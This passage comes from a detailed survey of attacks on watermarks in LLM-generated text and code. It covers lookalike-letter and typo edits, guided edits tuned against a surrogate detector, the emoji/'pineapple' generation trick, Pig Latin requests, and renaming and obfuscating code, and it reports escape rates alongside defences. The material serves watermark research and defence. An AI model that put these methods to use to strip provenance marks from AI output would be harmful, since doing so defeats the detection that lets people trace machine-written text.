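Zhang and colleagues count h + 3 affected positions for a lookalike letter and h + 1 for a replaced word, or four and two when h = 1. These counts exaggerate the difference, because putting a lookalike in "letter" destroys the same evidence as replacing it with "note", namely the evidence from "letter" and "arrived". The two extra tokens only dilute the remaining evidence, and some of them will be green by chance. If an attacker splits a random share p of the tokens into three pieces each, z falls to (1 − p)^(h+1) / √(1 + 2p) of its original value. For h = 1 and a tenth of the tokens, that is 0.74, compared with 0.81 for replacing whole words.

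The measured scores fit this formula better than they fit the count of positions. When Zhang and colleagues edited a tenth of the tokens, character edits lowered KGW's score 1.5 times as much as word replacement on text from OPT-1.3B and 1.2 times as much on text from LLaMA-3-8B. The formula predicts a ratio of 1.4, while the count of positions suggests 2.

Tokens can change even if nobody edits the text. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that writes "no" and "body" as separate tokens, which the detector may tokenize differently. A few mismatches hardly affect a statistical watermark, but they break a scheme that needs every token to match. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, tested a scheme called Bileve, which puts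 a digital signature on the tokens. The signature failed on 91.1% of unedited texts, but on none when the detector had the model's original tokens.

### Character edits compared with synonyms and paraphrase

In a 2026 paper at the security conference NDSS, Zhang and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One has no access to the detector and edits words at random. The other can send the detector a limited number of texts and get back scores. Neither knows which watermark the model uses.

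The researchers attacked KGW, Unigram, SynthID-Text, the unbiased watermark and DIP, a related scheme that also preserves the model's average probabilities. Most tests used 100-token continuations of news articles. The attacker could edit only a limited share of the tokens, changing one character in each. For comparison, the researchers also replaced random words with synonyms and paraphrased the texts with DIPPER. The table shows the share of OPT texts that escaped detection.

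| Watermark | Synonyms, 10% of tokens | Random character edits, 10% | Guided character edits, nominally 10% | DIPPER, 51–61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.2% | 22.3% | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Unigram | 5.2% | 7.9% | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| SynthID-Text | 7.1% | 13.7% | 42.1% | 62.3% |
| DIP | 59.2% | 65.9% | 84.5% | 97.8% |
| Unbiased watermark | 56.8% | 67.3% | 83.7% | 98.2% |

Lookalike letters were the most effective character edit, probably because they usually split a token into at least three pieces, while typos, deletions and insertions usually split it into two.

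When the attacker edited half of the tokens at random, between 91% and nearly 100% of the OPT texts escaped detection, more than with DIPPER. The paper concludes that character edits beat paraphrasing in every setting, but for Unigram on LLaMA text, 86.3% of DIPPER's paraphrases escaped, compared with 82.9% of texts with half of their tokens edited.

The escape rates at a 10% budget depend heavily on the short texts and strict thresholds. In the T5 experiment, unedited KGW text from OPT had an average z of 8.4 at 200 tokens, which implies about 6 at 100 tokens. With a threshold of 4, the average 100-token text would escape after losing about 2 points. Yet the AUC for KGW after random character edits to a tenth of the tokens was 0.999. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 98% of these texts. With 30% of the tokens edited,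 the AUC was 0.93 for character edits and 0.98 for synonyms. On the same assumptions, the detector would catch about 41% and 76% of those texts.

Watermarks are also easier to detect in longer texts after character edits. In a test of KGW on French text, random character edits to a tenth of the tokens let 12.1% of 100-token texts evade detection, but only 0.8% of 200-token texts. When the attacker edited half of the tokens, doubling the length made much less difference, and 91.4% of the 200-token texts still evaded detection.

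For SynthID-Text in English, the escape rate didn't fall as texts got longer, probably because the detector compared an average score with the same threshold at every length. Averages vary less in longer texts, so a provider could lower the threshold for them without flagging more human writing.

Fifteen people rated the quality of the texts on a scale from 0 to 3. The unedited watermarked texts averaged 2.63, paraphrases 2.48, texts with character edits 2.24 and texts with synonyms 1.26. The synonym attack was a weak comparison for the character edits, since it harmed the prose more and the watermark less. The character edits were also noticeable, since some were ordinary typos and even the paper's example "ť" is easy to spot.

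### Choosing where to edit

To find the edits that would most disrupt detection, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to imitate the detector, using 10,000 texts and between 5,000 and 50,000 queries to the real one. A search program then tried many sets of edits, repeatedly combining and altering those that most reduced the imitation detector's score.

On OPT text, this raised the average escape rate across the five watermarks from 35% to 65%. Picking the best of 1,500 random versions used the imitation detector just as often but reached only 46%. Guidance also helped the synonym attack, but only from 26% to 39%.

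The guided attack may have had a larger budget than the random one. The paper gives the guided attack's limit as 10% of tokens in one place, but reports the same OPT results with a limit of 13% in another. Three extra edits per text probably don't explain the whole gain, since even random character edits with budgets of up to 20% let an average of only 28% of the OPT texts escape detection across KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text, compared with 53% for guided edits.

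This attack also needs a numerical score from the detector for thousands of texts. A provider could make it harder by limiting queries or returning only a yes or no. Without detector access, an attacker can still look for words that are unusually common in the model's output. Doing so made little difference for most of the watermarks, but for Unigram on LLaMA text it raised the escape rate of the synonym attack from 5.6% to 37.2%, because the fixed green list makes the green words easier to identify.

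### Undoing the edits before detection

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended in 2023 that detectors clean up a text before testing it. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) calls this step crucial. The repair needed depends on the type of edit, and each repair has its own drawbacks.

| Edit | Repair | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Delete them | Persian and some Indian scripts use them |
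| Unusual spaces | Replace them with ordinary spaces | Can lose meaningful layout, as in code |
| Joined or full-width letters | Unicode normalization | Leaves Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes alone |
| Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes | Map them to Latin letters | Damages genuine Russian or Greek text |
| Changed capitals | Convert everything to lower case | Can change the model's own tokens |
| Typos, missing and swapped letters | Correct the spelling | May choose the wrong word or change a name |

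Unicode normalization converts different encodings of equivalent characters into a standard form. It doesn't treat a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" as equivalent because, as *Data interference* (2025) explains, lookalikes are separate characters with different meanings. A detector needs a separate table to map one to the other.

Feng and colleagues tested a clean-up that included such a table. Their watermark combines a SynthID-style signal that survives edits with a second signal that breaks when someone changes the visible text. Replacing 30% of the eligible characters with lookalikes lowered the detection rate from nearly 100% to 33.6% at a 1% false positive rate. Cleaning the text before detection restored the rate to 99.6%. When the model also used cleaned text to compute the hash during generation, the rate was 100%.

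Cleaning only at detection weakened the second signal, because it also changed parts of the model's original output. The share of altered texts that this signal exposed fell from 99.8% to 43.5%, compared with 98.3% when generation and detection used the same clean-up.

Repairing characters before detection seems to make an ordinary watermark only slightly harder to detect in unedited text. In *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*, Li (2026) found that deleting odd characters lowered KGW's AUC on unedited text from Qwen3-8B from 0.857 to 0.850, while Unicode normalization left it unchanged. False positives shouldn't rise much either, because a repair made without the key produces green tokens no more often than chance. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report false positive rates for their defended detectors.

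### Edits designed to survive the clean-up

Zhang and colleagues reply that, for any fixed defence, some edit can get past it. For example, an attacker can misspell a word and put a lookalike letter in it. Mapping the lookalike back to a normal letter still leaves a misspelling, which the spelling corrector may not change back to the original word.

Attacks designed around four defences let most LLaMA texts escape detection. On average across the five watermarks, 70% escaped after spelling correction, 67% after Unicode normalization and 63% after deletion of odd characters. The fourth defence turned the text into an image and read it back with character recognition software, and 68% escaped. With no defence, about 66% escaped under the ordinary guided attack.

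These results show that an attacker who prepares for a particular defence can often beat it. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the ordinary attack against the defended detectors, so their results don't show how much the defences help against an unprepared attacker. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that clean-up can help a great deal in that case. Zhang and colleagues also tested each defence separately, so a combination might work better.

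Li tested a more powerful attacker, whose search program used the real detector with its defence in place. Editing 5% of the words lowered KGW's AUC on Qwen3-8B text from 0.857 to 0.237. Deleting odd characters raised it only to 0.259, and Unicode normalization to 0.274. The watermark was already weak, and few attackers would have access to the detector, but the result shows that these repairs help little against edits chosen to withstand them.

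### Ignoring broken words or scoring smaller units

A detector could skip broken words instead of repairing them. It would ignore every piece of a misspelled word and the h tokens after it, and compute z from the remaining positions, which keep their full evidence. A share s = (1 − p)^(h+1) of the original positions would survive, and z would fall to √s of its original value. With a tenth of the tokens edited and h = 1, z would fall to 0.90 of its original value, compared with 0.74 without the defence.

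Character edits would then do less damage than replacing whole words, because replacements leave no broken words for the detector to recognise. Skipping words without regard to their colours shouldn't raise the false positive rate. However, nobody appears to have tested exactly this design, and it would miss typos that form real words, such as "form" for "from".

Li's alternative bases the watermark on bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The program favours tokens with many green bytes, and the detector counts those bytes without splitting the text into tokens. The detector ignores spaces and invisible characters, so inserting them has no effect. Other edits affect only the changed bytes and those just after them, no matter how they change the word's tokens.

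After the same attack on 5% of the words, this scheme's AUC was 0.530, better than KGW's 0.237 but still close to guessing. Before the attack, the scheme was less detectable than KGW (0.754 compared with 0.857). The byte detector also had a serious problem with false positives in an earlier test. With a threshold meant to flag one human text in 1,000, it flagged up to 8.8% of texts from a source not used to set that threshold. A version that counted only letters could also ignore inserted punctuation and digits, but its worst false positive rate was 28.4%.

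### Why removing hidden characters doesn't remove the watermark

Some watermarks consist of hidden characters. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) examines ten methods that use lookalike letters, unusual spaces or invisible characters. Replacing those characters with ordinary ones can remove these watermarks without changing any words.

KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text watermark text through the choice of words, not hidden characters. Running their output through a tool that strips hidden characters therefore leaves the tokens and the detection score unchanged. Anthropic states that Claude's text watermark also adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reported in August. The watermark would remain if someone retyped one of Claude's answers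 by hand.

Metadata belongs to a file rather than to the wording, so deleting it or copying the text into a new document doesn't affect the text watermark. A removal tool that strips only metadata and hidden characters leaves this watermark intact. It can also make the watermark easier to detect by removing invisible characters that someone had inserted to break up the tokens.

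## The emoji attack: asking the model for extra tokens and deleting them

Paraphrasing, translation, word replacement and character edits all start from a finished text, but someone who can prompt the watermarked model can interfere while it is writing. In the emoji attack, the user asks for an emoji or a stray word after every word of the answer and then deletes the additions. The remaining text is ordinary prose in the model's own words, but the deleted tokens influenced which words the watermark favoured. *On Evaluating The Performance of Watermarked Machine-Generated Texts Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) classes this as a "pre-text" attack because it begins before the text exists.

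Two other attacks have the same name. Wei and colleagues' Emoji Attack (2025) targets classifiers that screen text for harmful content, not watermarks. *RMCW* (2026), which presents a watermark designed to survive deletions, uses the name for a test whose sample text still has an emoji after every word. If someone added those emojis to a finished text, a detector could remove them and recover the original wording. In the attack described here, the user has already removed the emojis, and the detector has no record of them.

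### First descriptions

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the attack in January 2023, in the paper that introduced KGW, and credited it to the prompt engineer Riley Goodside. They cited a post from the same month in which Goodside wrote that adding emojis and then removing them "defeats" a watermarking proposal. Goodside probably meant Aaronson's proposal, since Aaronson had lectured on the subject in November 2022 and KGW was not yet public. The paper's illustration shows ChatGPT following such a request on 15 December 2022, so the idea is slightly older than the post. Kirchenbauer and colleagues called it a "generative attack", in which the user has the model alter its output in an easily reversible way, and considered such attacks the strongest they knew of.

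Aaronson's slides for a 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, describe a version in which the model is asked to write an essay on Shakespeare with the word "pineapple" between the words. Zhao and colleagues therefore list "Pineapple attack" as a second name for the emoji attack.

OpenAI also acknowledged the weakness in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It listed the attack, along with translation and rewording by another model, as a trivial way to defeat its own unreleased text watermark. When Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, Aaronson again named the emoji trick as a simple way to remove such marks, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*. Neither OpenAI nor Aaronson gave test results.

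### What the detector sees after the deletion

Suppose a model with a KGW watermark and h = 1 writes "Plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into sugar" with the same emoji after every word. Each word and emoji is one token. The table shows which token determines the green list for the first few words after "Plants".

| Word | During generation | During detection |
|---|---|---|
| use | emoji | Plants |
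| sunlight | emoji | use |
| to | emoji | sunlight |
| turn | emoji | to |

The two lists for each word are unrelated, so "use" is green in the detector's list with probability γ, whether or not it was green when the model chose it. With γ = 0.25, a text of 800 words might have had 440 green words during generation, but the detector will find only about 200, as it would in unmarked text. The expected z is zero, however long the text is.

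A longer hash context doesn't prevent the attack. With h = 4, the model's seed for each word comes from the two preceding words and their emojis, but the detector computes the seed from the four preceding words because the emojis are gone. The same reasoning applies to SynthID-Text and Aaronson's scheme, which also take their seeds from the preceding tokens. *Mark My Words* (2023), a comparison of watermarks, concludes that the attack defeats every scheme whose randomness depends on the text.

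Unlike a paraphrase, which leaves some words next to their old neighbours, the emoji attack keeps every word but changes what every word follows.

In practice, a little evidence of the watermark may survive. If the model splits a long word into two tokens, it puts the emoji after the whole word, so with h = 1 the second token keeps its colour when the emojis are deleted. However, these second tokens carry hardly any watermark. If they make up a tenth of all tokens and 30% of them are green instead of 25%, a detector with a threshold of z = 4 would need about 120,000 tokens to detect the watermark.

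Mistakes by the model would leave more of the watermark in the text. If the model omits a random tenth of the emojis, a tenth of the words keep their colour at h = 1. For text with an original green share of 0.55, the length needed for detection rises from about 33 tokens to 3,300. If the model instead stops adding emojis halfway through, the rest is ordinary watermarked text, which a search such as WinMax could find.

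### Watermarks that don't depend on neighbouring tokens

Unigram should withstand the attack, since deleting a word's neighbours can't change the word's colour. Aaronson said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) that if an attacker might change one word in every K, the watermark should score sequences of fewer than K tokens. His prototype scored sequences of five. The emoji attack removes every second token, so K is 2 and the watermark would have to score single tokens, as Unigram does.

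Under Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, the words left after the deletion match every second element of the key, so the detector would have to skip a key element, at a penalty, for almost every word. Deleting half the output also equals or exceeds the share of random edits that the watermark survived in their tests. Someone who suspected the attack could avoid the penalties by comparing the words with every second key element, but only if each word and each emoji took up exactly one token.

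### Putting the emoji back

A detector for a hashed watermark could also try to restore the missing tokens, though this is an inference from how the hash works, not an experimental result. The detector would insert a candidate emoji after every word, recompute the green lists and calculate z for the words alone. The correct emoji would restore the original contexts, while a wrong one would give a score near zero.

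The search would make false alarms more likely, but a stricter threshold could compensate. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% when trying 50,000 candidates, the detector needs a z threshold of about 5.1 for each candidate, instead of the 2.3 it would need for a single test. With γ = 0.25 and a green share of 0.55, a 200-word text has an expected z of 9.8 once the detector finds the right emoji.

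With h = 1, the same emoji comes before nearly every word, so the whole text has one green list, as with Unigram. A human text that often repeats a few words will score high on some of the 50,000 lists by chance. The detector can avoid this by counting each distinct word once. If the 200 words include 120 distinct ones with the same green share, the expected z is still about 7.6.

Restoration fails when the detector can't identify the inserted tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' "alphabet" version of the attack, the model inserts a different token each time, following a known sequence. A detector might identify alphabetical order, but not a sequence the user made up. Identifying the tokens would also be hard if the model inserted a new emoji after every word. Even with the right emoji, the detector has to reproduce the original tokens exactly, including any change in how neighbouring words split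 into tokens. Further edits to the text would also weaken the restored watermark.

### What the experiments show

Measurements of this attack are scarce. The 2022 ChatGPT example shows that a model could follow the request, but OpenAI had not deployed its watermark, so the example does not show how much the attack reduces detection. *Mark My Words* does not test the attack.

*A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced SIR, tested the attack on Llama-2-7B-chat with asterisks instead of emojis. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches with the share of flagged texts that are watermarked. KGW-1 has one fixed green list, like Unigram, while KGW-2 and KGW-4 base theirs on progressively longer token sequences.

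| Watermark | F1 before the attack | F1 after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| KGW-1 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| KGW-2 | 100 | 53.2 |
| KGW-4 | 100 | 49.7 |
| SIR | 100 | 98.6 |

As expected, detection collapsed for two of the watermarks but not for KGW-1 or SIR. KGW-1 doesn't use neighbouring tokens, and SIR takes its lists from the meaning of the preceding text, which a few asterisks hardly change. The scores for the other two don't prove that detection fell to chance, because the description of the test doesn't give the false positive rate. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, a detector that flags half of each at random has an F1 of 50, but so does one that catches a third of the marked texts and flags only 1% of the others.

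The same paper tested paraphrasing at several text lengths, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase text from LLaMA-7B. For KGW-2, the detection F1 after paraphrasing rose from 71.5 at 50 tokens to 93.2 at 600, and for KGW-4 it rose from 65.2 to 82.1. The paper gives only one result per watermark for the asterisk test, so the prediction that longer text doesn't help detection there is inferred from how the attack works.

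*A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) also used asterisks, with a LLaMA-7B chat model. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 88.8% of the attacked texts for Unigram and 75.5% for SIR. The paper's own scheme caught 87.0% at a 0.2% false positive rate. Its detector is a neural network trained with random disturbances to the token order. The comparison didn't include KGW with a hash context, the design that the attack should weaken most.

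Unigram's detection rate was above 99% on unedited text from the base LLaMA-7B model. The deletion itself may have little to do with the lower rate after the attack, because it leaves the colour of every word unchanged. Chat models tend to have less choice between words, which may have weakened the watermark. If the model also stopped at its usual length, asterisks would have taken up about half of its output and left the detector with half as many words.

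SIR had an F1 of 85.6 in this study, compared with 98.6 in the paper that introduced it. One possible reason is that this study withheld the prompt from the detector, which can change SIR's green lists, especially near the start of the text.

Neither study reports how often the model left out an asterisk or how good the remaining prose was. Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected the attack to need a strong model, because a weak one would write worse while following the rule. The attack also costs more, since a 1,000-word answer needs at least 1,000 extra tokens, and these leave less room in the model's context for the actual text. Current models follow instructions much better than Llama-2-7B did, so compliance is probably less of an obstacle now. A new experiment would be needed to find out whether the prose suffers.

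### Refusing the request or ignoring the extra tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed training models to refuse such requests by fine-tuning them on examples. In his slides, Aaronson suggests a filter for attempts to evade watermarking, like those that already block dangerous requests. Both defences leave the watermark unchanged, but they depend on recognising the request. A filter that looks for emojis could miss a request to insert the word "pineapple" instead, and one that blocks every request for separators between words would also block a teacher who needs them for a reading exercise.

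In his slides, Aaronson also suggests having the model identify the essay the user actually wants and watermark only that. In the plants example, the program would ignore the emojis when computing the hash. The green list for "use" would then depend on "Plants" during both generation and detection, so deleting the emojis would not weaken the watermark.

It might be enough to leave emojis out of the hash context in every text. Feng and colleagues' watermark treats lookalike letters similarly by computing the hash from cleaned text. An ordinary word such as "pineapple" is harder to handle. It is obviously out of place in an essay on Shakespeare, but a recipe may need it, and the program would have to predict, while the model is still writing, which uses the user will delete.

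### Asking for a simple code

A user can also ask for the answer in a simple code and decode it afterwards. Aaronson's slides mention Pig Latin, in which "sugar" becomes "ugarsay", and asking for the text in Spanish works the same way. These requests threaten a fixed green list more than the emoji attack does, because decoding "ugarsay" replaces the tokens that carried the watermark with one the model never generated, while deleting an emoji leaves the model's words intact.

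Kirchenbauer and colleagues give single-letter examples, such as asking the model to replace every "i" with a Cyrillic lookalike. The user changes the letters back before submitting the text, so a detector that corrects lookalikes won't find any. However, this damages only part of the watermark. In the plants sentence, with h = 1, it removes the evidence from "sunlight", "dioxide" and "into", which contain the letter, and from the words that follow them, but not from "use", "turn" and "carbon". A longer text would therefore help the detector, as it does after a paraphrase.

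Another of their examples replaces every "a" with "e". ChatGPT could do this in late 2022, but was noticeably less capable when it did. The change is also harder to undo, because "men" in the coded text could stand for "man" or "men".

Zhao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model writes in a secret code that swaps every token in the vocabulary for another. Decoding would replace every token the model wrote, and a detector without the codebook couldn't restore them. But they expected it to be very difficult for the model to write fluent prose in a code unlike anything in its training data.

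## Watermarked code rewritten without changing what it does

Rewriting a program is riskier than rewriting prose, because one wrong word can stop the program from running. But it is also much easier to automate, because software can rename every variable in a fraction of a second, then run the program to check that it still works. Code also starts with a weaker watermark than prose.

### Why code has little room for a watermark

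The rules of a programming language and the task determine many of the tokens in code. In Python, for example, a colon must follow the condition of an "if" statement, and a variable must keep the same name throughout. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that code generally has less watermarking than some other kinds of text. The watermark can still influence arbitrary choices, such as the wording of a comment.

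Making the watermark stronger can break the program. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows a function in which the right word after "return" was "sum". KGW had put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed. Without a watermark, the model StarCoder solved 33.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises with automatic tests. With KGW strong enough for a detection AUC of 0.90, it solved 25.3%.

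Lee and colleagues proposed SWEET, a variant of KGW that marks tokens only at positions where several tokens are plausible. At each position, the program computes the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, and favours green tokens only if the entropy is above a threshold. The detector ignores positions below the threshold.

Suppose a function has 100 tokens, of which 60 are forced and 40 are free, and γ = 0.25. If 15 of the forced tokens and 22 of the free ones are green, the ordinary test counts 37 green tokens, compared with 25 expected by chance, and z is 2.8. SWEET counts only the free tokens, so it finds 22 green ones, compared with 10 expected by chance. The excess is still 12, but the count varies less by chance among 40 tokens than among 100, so z rises to 4.4.

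The table compares the two schemes on three sets of Python problems, at settings that lower the model's success rate by roughly a tenth or less. "Caught" is the TPR at an FPR below 5%.

| Problems | Solved, no watermark | Solved, KGW | Caught, KGW | Solved, SWEET | Caught, SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
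| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

SWEET's detector has to run the model, or a smaller one like it, to recompute the entropies. It also works best with the original prompt, which is rarely available. With generic prompts, SWEET was less accurate but still beat KGW.

Lee and colleagues also renamed variables in 273 watermarked programs. Renaming all the variables lowered SWEET's AUC to about 0.8, because variable names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that just deleting comments greatly weakens SWEET and another code watermark, EWD. Code watermarks depend on arbitrary choices, which someone can change without breaking the program.

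### Rewriting one function

This Python function averages the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def average_positive(values):
    # keep a running total
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > 0:
            total = total + value
            count = count + 1
    return total / count
```

The next version gives the same results:

```python
def average_positive(a):
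    c = 0
    b = 0
    for d in a:
        if 0 < d:
            b += d
            c += 1
    return b / c
```

The second version has new variable names and no comment. The two lines that set the starting values are swapped, which is safe because neither depends on the other. The comparison is reversed, and each addition is written in a shorter form. Changes to spacing or line breaks can alter the tokens too.

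Renaming variables is enough to remove most of the watermark evidence. If each word and symbol is one token, and the comment and layout don't count, the original has 36 tokens. Renaming four variables changes 13 of them, because each name appears several times. With h = 1, the tokens right after the changed ones also lose their colours, so 24 of the 36 positions lose their evidence. The model had little choice about nearly all of the other 12, so those carried little evidence to begin with.

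A program can make these changes automatically by parsing the code into a syntax tree, a structured description that identifies each variable and every place it is used. It can then apply rules that preserve the code's behaviour and run tests to catch mistakes. Paraphrased prose can't be run to check that its meaning is unchanged. Tests can miss errors, however, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disappearing Ink* that no general method can decide whether any given program does what it should. Automatic rewriting therefore relies mainly on rules that preserve behaviour.

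### Five small changes

Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), in *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, tested how much a few such changes weaken KGW and Unigram. Two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA and CodeLlama, wrote Python functions for the HumanEval problems. The functions averaged only about 100 tokens, and the detector caught fewer than 30% of them before any changes, so the researchers tested three functions at a time, with γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 3.

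A program then made five random changes to the code, either all of one kind or a mixture. Each change renamed a variable, inserted code that never runs ("dead code"), added a print statement, or wrapped a statement in an error-handling block. The table gives the share of watermarked code that the detector caught.

| Five changes | KGW, LLaMA | KGW, CodeLlama | Unigram, LLaMA | Unigram, CodeLlama |
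|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 79% | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| Renamed variables | 57% | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| Print statements | 58% | 61% | 32% | 26% |
| Dead code | 38% | 45% | 1% | 3% |
| Error-handling blocks | 22% | 28% | 11% | 9% |
| Mixture | 34% | 35% | 14% | 12% |

Adding print statements changes what a program displays, so it doesn't strictly preserve the program's behaviour. The other changes damage the watermark more anyway, except for renaming in some cases.

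Unigram did worse than KGW throughout, although it should be more robust because its green list doesn't depend on preceding tokens. Repetition may explain this. Under Unigram, a green variable name counts as green every time it appears, so a few names can supply much of the evidence, and renaming one removes all the evidence from that name. The inserted dead code also repeats the same frame, so if that frame is mostly red, five copies can push the green share below chance.

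KGW's false positive rate rose from at most 1% to between 4% and 6% after the program inserted dead code or print statements, perhaps because the inserted code repeated token pairs that happened to be green. The results may therefore depend partly on the key. Counting each repeated sequence only once would reduce both the false positives and the dependence on the key.

### Obfuscating a whole program

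An obfuscator rewrites a whole program to make it hard to read without changing what it does. Zhang and colleagues tested four existing obfuscators, two for Python and two for JavaScript, on code from LLaMA-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The code carried KGW, SWEET or SynthID-Text watermarks, usually with a hash context of four tokens.

Before obfuscation, all three schemes had settings on LLaMA that reached an AUC above 0.9 while keeping more than 80% of the model's success rate. After obfuscation, only 9 of 1,280 AUC results fell outside 0.4 to 0.6, and none of those 9 came from settings that kept 80% of the success rate. Varying KGW's hash context from one to four tokens made no difference.

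The researchers also wrote their own obfuscator, which takes 100 random steps, and tested an idealised watermarking scheme that needs too much computation for real use. For each problem, the scheme generates 500 programs and keeps the working one with the most marked five-token sequences. The table gives average AUCs.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KGW on Python, compared with four kinds of unmarked code | 0.80 | 0.52 |
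| Best 43 Python settings of all three schemes, 100 random steps | above 0.80 in each | 0.51 |
| Idealised watermark on JavaScript | 0.97 | 0.51 |

Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that obfuscation can defeat any watermark based on short token sequences. They describe obfuscation as a random walk among programs that do the same thing. Each step makes a change that a later step could undo, such as adding or deleting a comment. After enough steps, the result depends only on which programs the walk can reach, not on which of them it started from.

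This part follows from standard theory, but it doesn't prove that the watermark disappears, because all the programs in a group might share a feature that carries it. If the rules only rename variables, for example, every program in the group keeps the same operators in the same order. The argument therefore relies on an assumption, which the paper calls distribution consistency, that the detector's results within each group follow the same distribution as its results for code in general. If that holds, the detection rate after obfuscation equals the false positive rate, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate misses 99% of the watermarked programs.

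To check the assumption, the researchers ran 30 random walks from each of 1,620 Python programs with a z above 4. For 3.9% of the programs, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the resulting scores matched those of unmarked code. The test would reject about 5% by chance even if the assumption were true, so the assumption seems sound for these schemes and rules. Thirty scores are too few, however, to rule out a small difference for any one program.

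The attack has a practical drawback, because a teacher or colleague would probably notice obfuscated code. Zhang and colleagues judged quality mainly by whether programs passed their tests, and they acknowledge that this doesn't measure readability. Readability matters less for code that nobody needs to read, such as scripts a website sends to a browser.

### Putting the watermark in the program's structure

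Some newer watermarks use coding choices that ordinary edits are less likely to change. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, mark finished Python code with a 24-bit identifier for the model that wrote it. The style of a variable name, such as `num_val` or `NumVal`, encodes two bits. A choice between equivalent forms, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, encodes one. A secret key assigns these choices to the bits of the identifier. A long file has several choices for each bit, and the decoder takes a vote among them. An error-correcting code then repairs some of the bits that are still wrong.

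The detector recovered the identifier from all 1,750 unedited files and found none in unmarked files. After eight variables were given random names, it still succeeded on 97.6% of files averaging 94 lines, but on only 1.6% of files averaging 42 lines, where the scheme used less error correction. An attack that reversed one kind of construct throughout a file lowered the success rate on the 94-line files to 29.9% when it targeted the order of operands, as in `a + b`.

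The researchers attacked each kind of construct separately, but someone who knows the scheme could reset all of them, along with the naming styles, in one pass. The marking program starts with this step to put every file into a standard form, so running it on marked code should erase the identifier. The marking could also introduce errors, since `a + b` and `b + a` are equivalent for numbers but not for text. The researchers report that all the marked files were valid Python, but not whether they still produced the same results.

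Strong language models removed this watermark almost completely when they rewrote the code. The identifier survived in none of the files rewritten by GPT-4.1 and in at most 1.6% of those rewritten by three other strong models. It survived in 32.8% of the files rewritten by GPT-3.5, a weaker model, which often kept some of the original names or structure.

Choi and colleagues prove that no watermark of this type can survive a rewriter whose output depends only on what the program does, for the same reason that no text watermark can survive a perfect paraphraser. They suggest adding a second watermark during generation. But that wouldn't help much if another company's model rewrote the program from scratch, because the new tokens would not depend on the first company's key.

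Xu, Liu and Yin (2026), in *SynMark*, keep the watermark in the choice of tokens but replace the hash of nearby tokens with a category assigned by a small neural network. They train the network on pairs of equivalent programs so that it assigns matching positions to the same category. The category and the key determine which tokens to favour and which part of an eight-bit message they encode. If a renamed variable's position keeps its category, the detector can still read the right part of the message.

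With DeepSeek-Coder, the detector read 87.0% of the bits correctly in unedited code and 83.8% after every identifier was renamed, compared with 50% for guessing. With a third model, OpenCoder, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 64.2% after random structural changes, even though the network had been trained on the same kinds of changes. If bit errors are independent, the whole message would be correct about 17% of the time before those changes and 3% after them. The study gives no false positive rate, because it tested only code known to carry a watermark, and it does not cover complete rewriting by another model.

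Other designs also rely on training or structural choices. *SWaRL* (2026) trains its watermark by reinforcement learning. It reports that renaming up to half of the identifiers reduced detection only slightly, but clearly weakened KGW and SWEET. *CLASP* (2025) embeds its watermark by choosing between equivalent constructs and detects it by comparing the code with its most likely original version. It reports good recovery even after GPT-4o rewrote the code, which is possible only if GPT-4o left some of the marked structure in place. *RoCoMark* (2026) argues that earlier schemes fail against such rewriting because their training included too few realistic examples.

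The developers reported these results themselves, and independent tests of similar schemes have been less favourable. Zhang and colleagues obfuscated 3,280 programs marked with ACW, a 2025 scheme by Zhimeng Guo and Minhao Cheng, and measured an AUC of 0.53. Choi and colleagues tested a different scheme with the same name, which marks code by applying 45 refactoring rules. Its detection rate fell from 100% to zero after any one kind of change, even renaming two variables.

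Zhang and colleagues also outline a watermark that chooses between equivalent functions from outside libraries, since ordinary obfuscators don't change these calls. They haven't tested it, and many programs would be too short for it. With half the options green, the detector would need at least 16 scored calls to reach z = 4, even if every one were green. An attacker could also add rules that swap the best-known equivalents.

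### Whether longer code helps

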